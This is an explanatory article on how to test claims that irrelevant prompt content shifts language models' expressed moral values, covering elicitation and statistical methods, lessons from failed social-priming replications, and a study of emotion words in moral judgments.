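# Do Task-Irrelevant Inputs Shift a Language Model's Expressed Values? How to Test the Claim

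## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer moral questions, and researchers have built many tests that record the answers. A model's *expressed values* are the moral judgments, preferences and priorities that its answers state or imply. The term describes only the answers and leaves open whether the model holds any values. Several studies report that expressed values shift when the prompt contains something irrelevant to the question, such as an anecdote, a picture or a word that suggests a mood. Psychologists studying social priming made similar claims about people.

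In one trial of such a study, a researcher might describe a hit-and-run to a model and ask whether it would help the victim (option A) or ignore the victim (option B). The researcher then asks again in a new conversation, this time with a photograph of garbage before the question. The photograph is unrelated to the accident and gives no reason to ignore the victim. If the model chooses A in the first conversation and B in the second, the photograph appears to have changed a moral choice.

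The example draws on *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which added unrelated stories and pictures to existing moral scenarios. The photograph is a *task-irrelevant input*, meaning text or an image that gives no good reason to answer differently. It is also a *distractor*, because the experimenter added it on purpose. The question with nothing added is the *no-distractor baseline*. A careful study also includes a *neutral control*, such as a photograph of a blank wall, because adding any picture might change a model's response.

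One pair of answers proves very little, because the model might have switched even if asked the same question twice, and a single letter doesn't show how close the decision was. The test therefore depends heavily on how the researcher elicits the model's answers.

### Eliciting values from a model

The hit-and-run trial is a *forced choice*, meaning that the instructions require the model to pick one of two options and give no other reply. Forced choices are easy to score, but the answer doesn't show whether the model has a firm conviction or picked at random. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared this format with one in which the model may also answer that the options are equal or that it depends. The extra options hardly matter for the hit-and-run. But when a dying relative asks for help to end their life, "it depends" may be the most accurate answer, and a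 forced choice makes the model say yes or no instead.

On a *rating scale*, a model answers with a degree. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) had models rate government actions that restrict a right from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement). Other numerical questions call for a frequency. For one template in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the model states in how many out of 100 situations like the one described it would take a given action.

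Samway and colleagues also collected *free text*, in which the model wrote a paragraph about the same scenario. This is closer to how people use chatbots. They used a second model, GPT-4.1, as a judge to turn each paragraph into a number, and checked its scores against those of two human annotators on 100 answers. Free-text scores therefore include the judge's errors as well as the model's own variability. In a distractor study, a judge model that also sees the distractor might react to it too.

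The choice of format can change the result. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which models' survey choices tended towards random once the researchers adjusted for the order and labels of the options. It cites another in which the effects of cultural alignment, the fit between a model's answers and a culture's values, were stronger when the model didn't have to pick from a fixed list.

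Next comes the reading of the answer. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. When the answer is a single letter, a researcher with access to those numbers can read the *answer probabilities* directly. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.72 and "B" 0.08, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. The probability of helping, given that the model picks one of the two, is then

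p(help) / (p(help) + p(ignore)) = 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90.

Shaw and colleagues used this method. They added up the probabilities of each letter's variants, such as those with a leading space, and averaged over both orders of the options. The method is useful for a distractor study because it can detect a drop from 0.97 to 0.92, which would rarely show up in one written answer. Its drawback is that the most likely first token often differs from the answer the model goes on to write. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) discusses this mismatch along with other problems of forced-choice scoring.

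Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, so the answer's probability depends on what they have just written. In one condition, *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) has the model write two to four sentences of reasoning, then measures the probability of "yes". A second run could produce different reasoning and therefore a different probability.

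Many commercial providers hide the probabilities, so researchers use *repeated sampling*: they ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. A setting called *temperature* controls how much the answers vary. At temperature 1 the model draws each token with the probability it has computed; lower settings favour the more likely tokens, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely one. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, introduced MoralChoice, the set of scenarios that includes the hit-and-run, and sampled at temperature 1. They put every scenario in six forms (three wordings, each with the options in both orders) and drew five answers per form where the right action was obvious and ten where it was not, for a total of 30 or 60 answers per scenario. Ten answers would give only a coarse estimate, because a model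 that helps with probability 0.9 will quite often help eight times out of ten, or all ten.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the variation, unless the researcher wants to study the model at that setting. At temperature 0, any probability of a yes above one half becomes 1. A photograph that cut the probability of helping from 0.95 to 0.55 would therefore have no visible effect, while one that cut it from 0.51 to 0.49 would appear to reverse the model's answer completely. Setting the temperature to 0 also doesn't reliably remove the noise. In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Temperature 0 rounds each of them to 0 or 1, which triples the variance of the scores across questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

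All of these methods collect answers about what the model would do in hypothetical situations. Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which their choices show. Researchers apply both terms to language models but don't fully agree on what they mean. Mahajan and colleagues count a choice in a detailed written dilemma as revealed. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) uses the term only for choices the model must act on, by performing the task it has picked. The hit-and-run trial yields a stated preference under that stricter definition.

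### Three claims in one

Suppose a researcher runs many such scenarios and the garbage changes some answers. Reports of such a finding tend to conflate three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

**Answers become less stable.** On this claim, the model contradicts its earlier answers more often when the garbage is in the prompt. Switches in either direction count, and their rate has to be compared with the model's *chance disagreement*, which is how often it contradicts itself when the prompt hasn't changed. Say the model switches on 6 scenarios in 100 when the researcher repeats the same prompt, and on 8 in 100 when the photograph is added. The second figure is the *flip rate*, and only the difference of 2 in 100 can be attributed to the photograph. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) includes this check as a null test, which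 compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model. The difference between them should be zero, and any that remains is noise.

**Answers move in a predictable direction.** This claim requires the garbage to make the model less helpful, not just more likely to switch answers. Suppose the photograph lowers the probability of the decent action by 10 percentage points in half the scenarios and raises it by 10 in the other half. The *magnitude of change*, which averages the changes without their signs, is 10 points, but the *net shift*, which keeps the signs, is zero. This result would show that the photograph affects the model's answers but doesn't move them in any overall direction.

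Evidence for a direction is a net shift in the direction the researchers predicted beforehand that exceeds the shift from a neutral control. The shift has to hold over many unpleasant pictures, because a photograph of garbage differs from a photograph of a wall in colour, clutter and much else besides unpleasantness. A shift can also have a consistent direction while almost no written answers flip, for example if the probability of helping falls from 97% to 95% in every scenario.

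**The model's values have changed.** This claim makes headlines, but it is the one the trial is furthest from testing. The trial records answers, and things other than values could shape them. A confusing prompt might make the model more likely to choose the letter B. The photograph might also lead the model to treat the question as a continuation of a grim story in which people do walk past.

It is also unclear what "changed" could mean. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so a new conversation without the photograph starts from the same place as before. Kaplan uses *disposition* for a model's stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, and tests for drift after further training has altered the parameters. Someone who says that a photograph changed a model's values must mean something weaker, presumably a temporary change in a general tendency.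 To support even that claim, the shift would have to appear in other question formats as well as A-or-B questions, in other situations that involve the same value, and in tasks the model carries out.

### The statistics, with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher runs 64 scenarios like the hit-and-run and reads the probability of the decent action in each. The average is 96% at baseline and 91% after the garbage, a shift of 5 *percentage points* (one percentage subtracted from the other). Equivalently, the chance of ignoring the victim more than doubles, from 4% to 9%. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second makes the change sound much larger.

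The *standard deviation* measures how widely a set of numbers scatters around its average. Suppose it is 10 points across the 64 scenarios in each condition, and 8 points across the 64 differences between conditions.

*Cohen's d* is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, here 5 / 10 = 0.5. The psychologist Jacob Cohen labelled 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the differences instead, which gives 5 / 8, or about 0.63, from the same data. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) explains how these calculations differ between studies that compare separate groups and studies that measure the same subjects twice. Cohen's labels also suit models less well than people. If a model takes the decent action almost every time, the standard deviation may be only 2 points,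 and a shift of 1 point would then give the same "medium" 0.5.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, made by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies if its assumptions held. Miller's formula for paired questions divides the standard deviation of the differences by the square root of the number of questions: 8 / √64 = 1 point. The interval extends 1.96 times that amount on either side of the estimate, from roughly 3 to 7 points. Comparing the two averages as if they came from unrelated sets of scenarios would widen the interval to 1.5 to 8.5 points, which is why Miller recommends using question-by-question differences.

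Miller's calculation treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool of possible questions, so the interval accounts for chance variation in which scenarios the researcher picked. It does not account for the choice of photograph. A study with 64 scenarios and one picture of garbage has sampled only one unpleasant picture. Asking each scenario in six wordings also does not produce 384 independent observations, because answers to the same scenario tend to resemble each other.

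The *p-value* is the probability of a shift at least this far from zero if the photograph had no effect and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. In the example it is far below 0.001. It is not the probability that the photograph has no effect, a misreading that *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) documents among students, researchers and statistics teachers. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) warns that a small p-value does not make an effect large or important. That warning matters more for models than for people, because it is much easier to ask a model extra questions. With 6,400 scenarios and the same scatter, a shift of 0.3 points would give a p-value of about 0.003.

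### Who relies on the answer

People who publish value benchmarks need to know whether a score reflects the model alone or also depends on task-irrelevant input in the prompt. Suppose two models score 2 points apart on helping, and irrelevant input lowers the higher score by 5 points but doesn't affect the other. Their ranking then depends on whether the test prompts contain such input, and real prompts usually contain some. If both models lose 5 points, their scores change but their ranking stays the same. If the changes cancel out across scenarios, the average score also stays the same, and the changes matter only when someone quotes the model's answer to a particular dilemma.

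People use expressed values to infer how a model will act elsewhere. The usual reason, given by Mahajan and colleagues, is that as models take on work that involves acting as well as answering, the risks depend on what they tend to do as well as what they can do. *AI Revealed Preferences* raises a more everyday worry, that a model which favours some tasks may steer conversations towards them or put less effort into others. If a company is deciding whether to let a model handle insurance claims that arrive with photographs of wrecked kitchens, a 5-point shift on A-or-B questions is a reason to test the claims handling itself, but a poor estimate of what that test would find. A shift of zero would be a poor reason to skip the test.

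## How the evidence for social priming failed

From the 1990s onwards, social psychologists reported that small, incidental cues changed how people behaved. Students walked more slowly after reading a few words about old age, and did better on a quiz after thinking about professors. Psychologists call this *social priming*, and the claim resembles the one about a language model and a photograph of garbage. For years it looked well supported, because many published experiments reported large effects and significant p-values. When other teams repeated the experiments, most of the effects did not reappear.

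### Semantic and social priming

A *prime* is something a person encounters that affects their response to what comes next. *On the psychology of environmental preferences* describes the classic demonstration, in which people see a string of letters and decide as quickly as possible whether it forms a word. They recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "airplane". The usual explanation is that memory links related concepts, so activating one makes the others easier to retrieve.

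This is *semantic priming*, and the evidence for it is good, partly because a word-recognition experiment can repeat the comparison over dozens of word pairs for each person, which averages out a lot of noise. Social priming adds a further step, in which the activated concept also affects judgements, attitudes or actions. Someone who has just read "bingo" and "wrinkle" should find it easier to think of old age, and should then walk more like an old person. Other teams could not reproduce this further step.

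### Old age and walking speed

In 1996 Bargh, Chen and Burrows gave 30 students at New York University what they described as a test of language ability. Each of its 30 items listed five words, and the student wrote a grammatical sentence using four of them. One group's lists included words associated with old people, such as "Florida", "bingo", "wrinkle" and "grey", but none that referred to slowness. The other group got neutral words such as "thirsty" and "clean". As each student left, a confederate who seemed to be waiting for a professor timed the student's walk along 9.75 metres of corridor with a hidden stopwatch. Students who had read the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. In a second experiment with 30 new students, the averages were 8.20 and 7.23 seconds.

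The researchers also questioned 19 other students about the test, and only one had noticed a connection with old age. To check whether the words had simply made people sad, they measured the mood of another 33. Those who had read the old-age words were, if anything, slightly more cheerful.

*Elderly Priming*, an essay on Replication Index, a blog that audits psychological research, puts the two walking effects at d = 1.04 and d = 0.79. Both are very large for such a slight intervention. But with 15 students in each group, a difference had to reach about d = 0.75 to be significant, so the second effect was barely significant.

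Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the study in Brussels with 120 students. They translated the words into French and replaced some with words that people in a survey had associated with old age. They timed the students with hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and used sealed envelopes to keep the experimenters from seeing which version of the test a student had. The students who read the old-age words took 6.27 seconds and the others 6.39, a tiny difference in the direction opposite to the one predicted.

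The Brussels team then tested whether an experimenter's expectations could produce the effect. They recruited ten new experimenters, told half that primed students would walk more slowly and half that they would walk faster, and this time let them know who had read the old-age words. When the experimenters expected slower walking, the sensors recorded 6.95 seconds for primed students and 6.52 for the others. When they expected faster walking, the sensors recorded almost no difference (6.07 and 6.01), but the experimenters' own stopwatch times were shorter for primed students, at 5.80 seconds against 6.43. Expectations apparently affected both the walking and the timing. This second experiment had only 50 participants, though, so its results are open to some of the same doubts as the original's.

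It is also unclear whether expectations explain the 1996 result. Doyen and colleagues wrote that the original paper reported no precaution to keep the experimenter who gave the test from knowing the student's group. But Bargh and colleagues did report that, as a precaution, the experimenter packed the tests in advance and picked a packet at random. The experimenter could still have glanced at a completed sheet, which the Brussels team found was enough to reveal the group, but nobody can now establish whether that happened.

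### Professors and trivia

Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported in 1998 that thinking about intelligence improves performance. Some participants imagined and described the life of a typical professor, and others did the same for a soccer hooligan. Everyone then took a general-knowledge quiz that the researchers presented as unrelated. The professor group answered 55.6% of the questions correctly and the hooligan group 42.5%. More than 800 later works cited the study.

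Shanks and colleagues found no such effect in nine experiments, reported in *Priming Intelligent Behavior* in 2013. Dijksterhuis then volunteered to help design a definitive test. To check the procedure, the original authors and a colleague first reran it twice. The overall gaps were only 2 to 3 points and came entirely from the men, whose gaps were 9.3 and 7.6 points.

*Registered Replication Report* (O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) gives results from 40 laboratories in 19 countries that used a procedure Dijksterhuis had helped to develop. Students wrote for five minutes about life as a professor or a hooligan, then answered 30 trivia questions. The main analysis covered 4,493 students at the 23 laboratories that had recruited at least 25 men and 25 women for each condition. The professor group scored 0.14 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.71 to 1.00.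 This interval rules out both the original 13 points and the 2 to 3 points from the authors' own reruns. The effect was about zero for both men and women. When all 40 laboratories were included, the hooligan group scored 0.02 points higher.

One result in the data does favour priming. Nearly two thirds of the students thought the two tasks might be linked, and suspicion could spoil an effect that is supposed to work unnoticed. Among the third who saw neither a link nor an influence on their score, the professor group scored 2.3 points higher, with an interval from 0.8 to 3.9. This is weak evidence because the subgroup analysis was exploratory, and when the researchers included all 40 laboratories, the gap fell to 1.2 points, with an interval that included zero. The students also reported their suspicions after the quiz, so excluding the suspicious students could have removed different kinds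 of people from the two groups.

### Hostile words and a man named Donald

A 1979 experiment by Srull and Wyer resembles the distractor studies on language models more closely than the walking-speed and trivia experiments do, because its participants read some text and then judged someone's conduct. They first unscrambled short sentences, of which either 80% or 20% described something hostile, such as "break his nose". Then they read about a man named Donald, who insists that a waitress replace all the silverware because it is dirty, and rated his character on scales from 0 to 10. The group with mostly hostile sentences rated Donald about 3 points more hostile than the other group did. Each group had eight people in the comparison that later teams chose to repeat.

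McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, repeated the experiment in 26 laboratories, 22 of which recruited enough students for the main analysis. Among the 5,610 students in that analysis, the difference was 0.08 points, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.16. This is statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but less than a thirtieth of the original effect. The students' ratings of ambiguous actions, such as refusing to let a salesperson into the house, differed by 0.08 points in the opposite direction.

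The replication team had to write new word lists because the original ones no longer existed. Students also did the tasks in classrooms as part of a larger packet, which Wyer considered a potentially meaningful change. The original study was itself an unreliable basis for comparison, because Wyer acknowledged that its published statistics might contain an error.

McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues, in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*, tried to address the limitations of the first project. Each of their 29 laboratories ran a *close replication*, which follows the original materials and procedure as exactly as possible, and a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea by a different method. The effect was d = 0.09 in the close replication and d = 0.05 in the conceptual one, and neither differed reliably from zero. The researchers advised colleagues to stop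 spending resources on searching for hostile priming with methods like these.

### Seventy close replications

Three famous experiments could be unrepresentative, so Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) gathered all the close replications they could find for *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*. They included only replications that named the original experiment, tried to follow its methods exactly, and measured thoughts, attitudes or behaviour. They excluded studies that measured only faster responses to related words, which is semantic priming. That left 70 replications of 49 findings. The original studies had 3,087 participants and the replications had 30,372.

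In 66 of the 70 repeats (94%) the effect was smaller than in the original. The average fell from d = 0.72 to d = 0.14, and only 12 repeats (17%) produced a significant effect in the original direction. The factor that best predicted success was who had run the repeat:

| Team | Repeats | Significant in the original direction | Average d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included an author of the original | 18 | 12 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.58) |
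| Independent | 52 | 0 | 0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

The 0.40 figure is somewhat uncertain, since it falls to 0.28 in an analysis that assumes the same amount of real variation in both sets of repeats. The result for independent teams barely changes under that assumption. Zero successes out of 52 is also about what one would expect if there were no effect. Each repeat would then have a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the predicted direction, so 52 repeats would produce about one such result on average, and none roughly a quarter of the time.

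Larger repeats did worse than smaller ones. Repeats with *preregistration*, a public, dated record of the hypotheses and analysis made before data collection, also did worse, with 1 of 27 succeeding compared with 11 of the 43 without it. All 12 successes came from teams that included an original author, so these patterns are hard to separate from the effect of who was on the team.

Mac Giolla and colleagues find it hard to believe that the original authors succeeded where everyone else failed because they had a skill the others lacked, since more than 160 researchers took part in the independent repeats. They point to a correspondence between Dijksterhuis and a critic, Schimmack, which suggests that the original researchers made liberal use of questionable practices, such as not reporting results when the predicted effect failed to appear. The same practices would produce the same successes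 a second time.

The 49 findings in the review were not a random sample, and the independent teams that tested 35 of them may have chosen effects they already doubted. Mac Giolla and colleagues therefore do not claim that social priming never happens, but they conclude that its advocates now carry the burden of proof.

### How small studies inflate an effect

Many experiments can agree on a large effect when the true effect is close to zero, even without fraud. Small samples and a preference for significant results are enough to cause *effect-size inflation*, the overstatement of effects that occurs when mainly significant results are published.

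Suppose the true effect of some prime is d = 0.1, and a researcher tests it on two groups of 20 people. The standard test divides the difference between the groups by its standard error, which is the amount the difference would typically vary by chance from one such study to the next. With 40 people the result is significant if this ratio exceeds 2.02. In units of d, the standard error is about √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.316, so the smallest significant effect is

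2.02 × 0.316 = 0.64.

In a study of this size, a positive estimate is statistically significant only if it is at least six times the true effect of 0.1. Significant positive estimates average nearly 0.8.

If 1,000 teams ran this experiment, about 50 would get a significant effect in the predicted direction, about 12 would get one in the opposite direction, and the rest would get no significant effect. If journals published only the 50, every published experiment would report a substantial effect. A researcher who believed them and planned a follow-up for d = 0.8 would calculate that 26 people per group gave an 80% chance of success, but the real chance would be about 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1, the follow-up would need nearly 1,600 people per group.

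Flexible analysis gives each team several chances to cross the threshold, because researchers can drop a few participants, switch to another outcome or stop collecting data when the result looks favorable. More than 50 of the 1,000 teams will then have a publishable result.

The published priming studies fit this account well. The median original study in Mac Giolla and colleagues' review had 57 participants, so an effect had to reach about d = 0.53 to be significant. If there were no real effect and journals printed only significant results in the predicted direction, studies of that size would average about 0.64. The actual average was 0.72. A real effect of 0.72 would also produce that average, so the comparison can't show whether the effect is real. But because selective publication alone could produce an average nearly as high, the published average is weak evidence for priming, and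 the independent replications should count for much more.

### The case for priming

The best evidence for social priming comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined 862 effects from 351 studies that compared a prime with a neutral control and measured behaviour. The average effect was d = 0.37, and it remained stable after several statistical corrections for unpublished results. *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* (Latham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defends a narrower claim, that words and pictures about achievement affect behaviour at work. It reports that an earlier meta-analysis found a moderate effect and that an independent researcher saw little sign of publication bias in that analysis.

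Pooling studies makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove a bias that the studies share. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) raises this objection to Dai and colleagues. In the example of the 1,000 imaginary teams, a meta-analysis of the 50 published experiments would report an effect of nearly 0.8 with a narrow confidence interval, although the true effect is 0.1. Dai and colleagues made a serious attempt to correct for this bias, but their corrections depend on assumptions about which results are missing and why, and Mac Giolla and colleagues note that no correction works well under all conditions.

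Preregistered studies offer a more direct check because researchers commit to their plans in advance. According to Replication Index, the preregistered studies in Dai and colleagues' own data average d = 0.02. Most of these were replications, which may lean towards findings that people already doubted, so 0.02 could be too low for priming as a whole. Even so, the gap between 0.37 and 0.02 is hard to explain without substantial selection in the rest of the data. Dai and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of reminders of money that found significant effects in published and unpublished reports but not in preregistered ones.

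Other defenders argue that the failures prove little, because priming depends on conditions that nobody fully understands. The psychologists Joseph Cesario, Wolfgang Stroebe and Fritz Strack made versions of this argument in 2014. A prime works through associations, which vary with culture, age and setting. If a replication fails, the original finding may have been false, or the new setting may have lacked something the effect needs, and we can't tell which from the failed result alone.

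Bargh had already raised specific possibilities of this kind about the Brussels study. Its language test had an old-age word in every item, which might have made the theme too obvious, and Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness. Both suggestions are reasonable. "Florida" probably brings retirement to mind more readily in New York than in Brussels. The Brussels team ran another study that addressed these objections, and Replication Index reports that it failed as well.

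Hidden conditions can explain away any failed replication. Replication Index gives an early example. In 1998 Dijksterhuis and colleagues used old-age words in two experiments and found small, non-significant slowing (d = 0.25 and d = 0.29). They suggested that a judgement task between the words and the walk had wiped out most of the effect. The results could have counted as the first failed replication of the walking study, but they entered the literature as a discovery about when priming works.

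Daniel Simons, another psychologist, answered the argument in 2014. In Mac Giolla and colleagues' summary, Simons accepts that a team can provide initial evidence by repeating its own finding, but holds that only independent teams can verify it. If an effect appears only for its discoverers, under conditions they can't specify or test, it is unclear what the finding adds to knowledge. A defender of the effect can meet this demand by specifying the conditions in advance and letting an independent team run the experiment.

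The independent repeats also provide evidence against hidden conditions. If the effect appeared in some settings but not others, a few of the 52 repeats should have used the right setting by luck, and the results should have varied more than chance alone would produce. Mac Giolla and colleagues found almost no variation beyond chance, so the hidden-conditions argument holds only if all 52 repeats missed the right setting.

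### Priming compared with the rest of social science

Failed replications are common well beyond priming. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Most of the new studies were large enough to almost certainly detect an effect of the original size. Counting each paper once, 49.3% replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. The rate was 49.0% in psychology and similar in business research and sociology. The median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones, or from about d = 0.5 to d = 0.2 for two groups of equal size.

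Readers of a typical paper from these fields should therefore expect roughly even odds of replication and an effect less than half as large as reported. Social priming did far worse, with 17% of all replications succeeding and none of the independent ones. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Tyner and colleagues started from a random sample of papers, while the priming teams chose their own targets, many of which predate 2009. If the priming teams tended to choose doubtful studies, that could explain part of the gap between 49% and zero, but probably not all of it.

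### What changes when the subject is a model

A study of language models can avoid some of the problems that undermined social priming, most obviously small samples. Running the professor test on about 6,500 students took 40 laboratories, but one researcher can send 6,500 prompts to a model in an afternoon. Researchers who work with models therefore don't have to rely on groups of 20, which are too small to detect anything but a large difference reliably.

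Cheap, fast data collection also makes selective reporting easier. A researcher can test a hundred distractors in a week, and if none has any effect, about five will still reach significance at the 5% level. Reporting only those five would repeat the priming literature's problem within one laboratory. And 6,500 answers from one model are in some ways like 6,500 answers from one person, because they measure that model very precisely but provide little evidence about others.

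Exact repetition is often possible too. Tyner and colleagues remark that, strictly, no replication with people is exact, because participants, places and times always differ. With a model whose parameters are public, another team can use the same parameters, prompts and settings, so that only random sampling differs. Commercial providers may change or withdraw a model, which makes exact repetition impossible. A researcher can also publish every word the model received, including material like the lost word lists from 1979, which leaves much less room for hidden conditions. But an exact rerun of the garbage trial would still test only one unpleasant picture.

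The third difference is that a model processes the whole prompt, whereas a student may skim the word lists. Priming researchers spent a lot of effort finding out which students had noticed what, but an experimenter testing a model knows that the distractor reached it. Students may also guess what the experiment is about, and this remains a problem with models. A model's training data may well include the famous priming experiments, so it could recognise a new one with the same design.

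The distractor always enters the model's computation, so it will usually change the answer probabilities at least slightly. The near-zero average effect in people is therefore no reason to expect zero effect in models. For the same reason, detecting a difference, which was the whole question in the walking study, shows very little in a study of models.

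## Deciding whether an input is irrelevant

A distractor study treats a changed answer as a fault, which is fair only if the added text or picture gave the model no reason to change it. Suppose the hit-and-run prompt also mentions that a paramedic is already kneeling beside the victim. A model that becomes less likely to stop has responded sensibly, because the victim now needs its help less. Even a photograph of garbage could give the model a reason, because it might take the photograph to show the street where the accident happened and infer that stopping there is dangerous.

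Researchers need to decide whether an input is relevant before they collect any answers. Extra trials would measure a shift in the model's expressed values more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether the shift was a mistake.

### Why readers look for a purpose

People usually assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning something. The philosopher Paul Grice made this one of his maxims of conversation, and Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, argues that people bring the assumption into psychology experiments. An experimenter who supplies useless information breaks the rule, but the participants don't know that, so they try to find a use for the information.

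Schwarz, Strack, Hilton and Naderer tested this idea on 44 German students in *Base rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation* (1991). The students read a description of a man from a group that was 30% engineers, and estimated the probability that he was an engineer. The average estimate was 76% when a psychologist had supposedly written the description, and 40% when a computer had supposedly drawn the same sentences at random. With so few students, the size of this gap is very uncertain, but Schwarz describes a similar result from Wright and Wells in 1988. In that study, participants judged a writer's real opinion from an essay arguing an assigned position, and they relied on the essay less after hearing that their materials were randomly selected and might include irrelevant information.

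This assumption of relevance probably isn't the whole explanation. In psychology, the *dilution effect* is the finding that useless details weaken the influence of useful ones. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005), the effect did not appear when participants had reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied. But *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (Kemmelmeier, 2007) reanalysed those data and found at most weak support for this explanation. *The dilution effect* reports studies that used witness testimony to minimise conversational cues and still found the effect.

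A language model learns from text whose writers mostly follow Grice's maxim, and developers then train it to respond to what users give it. Random paragraphs in front of questions are probably rare in that material, so the model gets little practice at ignoring them. Much smaller details can also carry information. For example, whether a story calls a person "I" or "she" indicates whose account the reader is getting.

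### Emotion words in moral situations

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added only a word or a short phrase to each question. They took 4,678 everyday situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing ones on which the dataset recorded no broad agreement. For each situation, GPT-5.1 picked one of six positive and one of six negative emotions and worked them into the text. For example, someone buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models then rated the original and both new versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

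The study also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, arranged in 252 groups of four nearly identical sentences, two reasonable and two unreasonable. In one group, the speaker expects a boyfriend to pay for dinner. The claim is reasonable if it is their anniversary and unreasonable if the speaker has cheated on him. All four claims in a group were tested with the same pair of emotions. Saim and Jiang counted how often an emotion reversed which kind of claim had the higher average rating.

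| Model | Rating shift, positive emotion | Rating shift, negative emotion | Order reversed (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

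The shifts come from the Reddit situations, and the reversals come from the claims about what people deserve. Saim and Jiang conclude that positive emotions raise ratings and negative ones lower them, and four of the seven models fit that pattern in both directions. Stronger models generally shifted less. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash shifted by at most 0.24 points and reversed the order in 3% or 4% of groups.

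The study's formula counts a tie between the reasonable and unreasonable claims as a reversal. It also counts cases where the model originally had the order wrong and the emotion corrected it. Some of the reversals in the 20% figure may therefore not be errors.

### Was the emotion irrelevant?

Saim and Jiang didn't let GPT-5.1 explain why the narrator felt an emotion, so that the emotion word would act as a "pure affective signal". Their templates make it hard to accept that the word acts this way. One begins "Out of [emotion]", which states a motive, and people routinely consider motives when they judge an act. Another uses an adverb such as "angrily", which describes how the narrator acted. The other two, "Feeling [emotion]" and "In my [emotion]", are vaguer but still describe the narrator's state of mind at the time.

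Remorse is the clearest case. The Sentencing Council (2019), which issues guidelines to judges in England and Wales, lists it as a reason for a lighter sentence. Remorse raised ratings in much the same way, which Saim and Jiang call paradoxical because it is a negative emotion. The Council also warns that simply asserting remorse may not be enough, and "feeling remorse" is a bare assertion. A model that raises its rating because of that phrase may be too easily persuaded, but remorse can still be relevant.

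Remorse could also reasonably lower a rating. Someone who feels remorse while buying the puppy apparently thinks the purchase is wrong and goes ahead anyway. That may make the person seem more conscientious but the act worse. A single scale of acceptability doesn't separate judgments of the person from judgments of the act, so neither a higher nor a lower rating is clearly an error.

Saim and Jiang's explanations also imply that the emotion is relevant. They suggest that relief lowers ratings because it shows that the narrator expected trouble, and that pride can look callous. In both cases the model would be using the emotion to infer something about the act or the person. The emotion may even be what the model is judging. *Feeling Rules in Language Models* (2026) uses 1,320 short scenarios to test whether models consider an emotion appropriate to a role and setting, and finds large differences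 between models.

The claims about what a speaker deserves are better evidence of a fault. A speaker's mood has little bearing on whether an anniversary justifies expecting dinner. If the emotion affected all four claims in a group equally, the order of their ratings would stay the same. A reversal therefore suggests that the emotion interfered with telling reasonable claims from unreasonable ones. Remorse complicates this, because it fits a speaker who has cheated much better than one with an anniversary. Remorse raised GPT-OSS-20B's ratings of unreasonable claims by 1.70 points and of reasonable ones by only 0.53.

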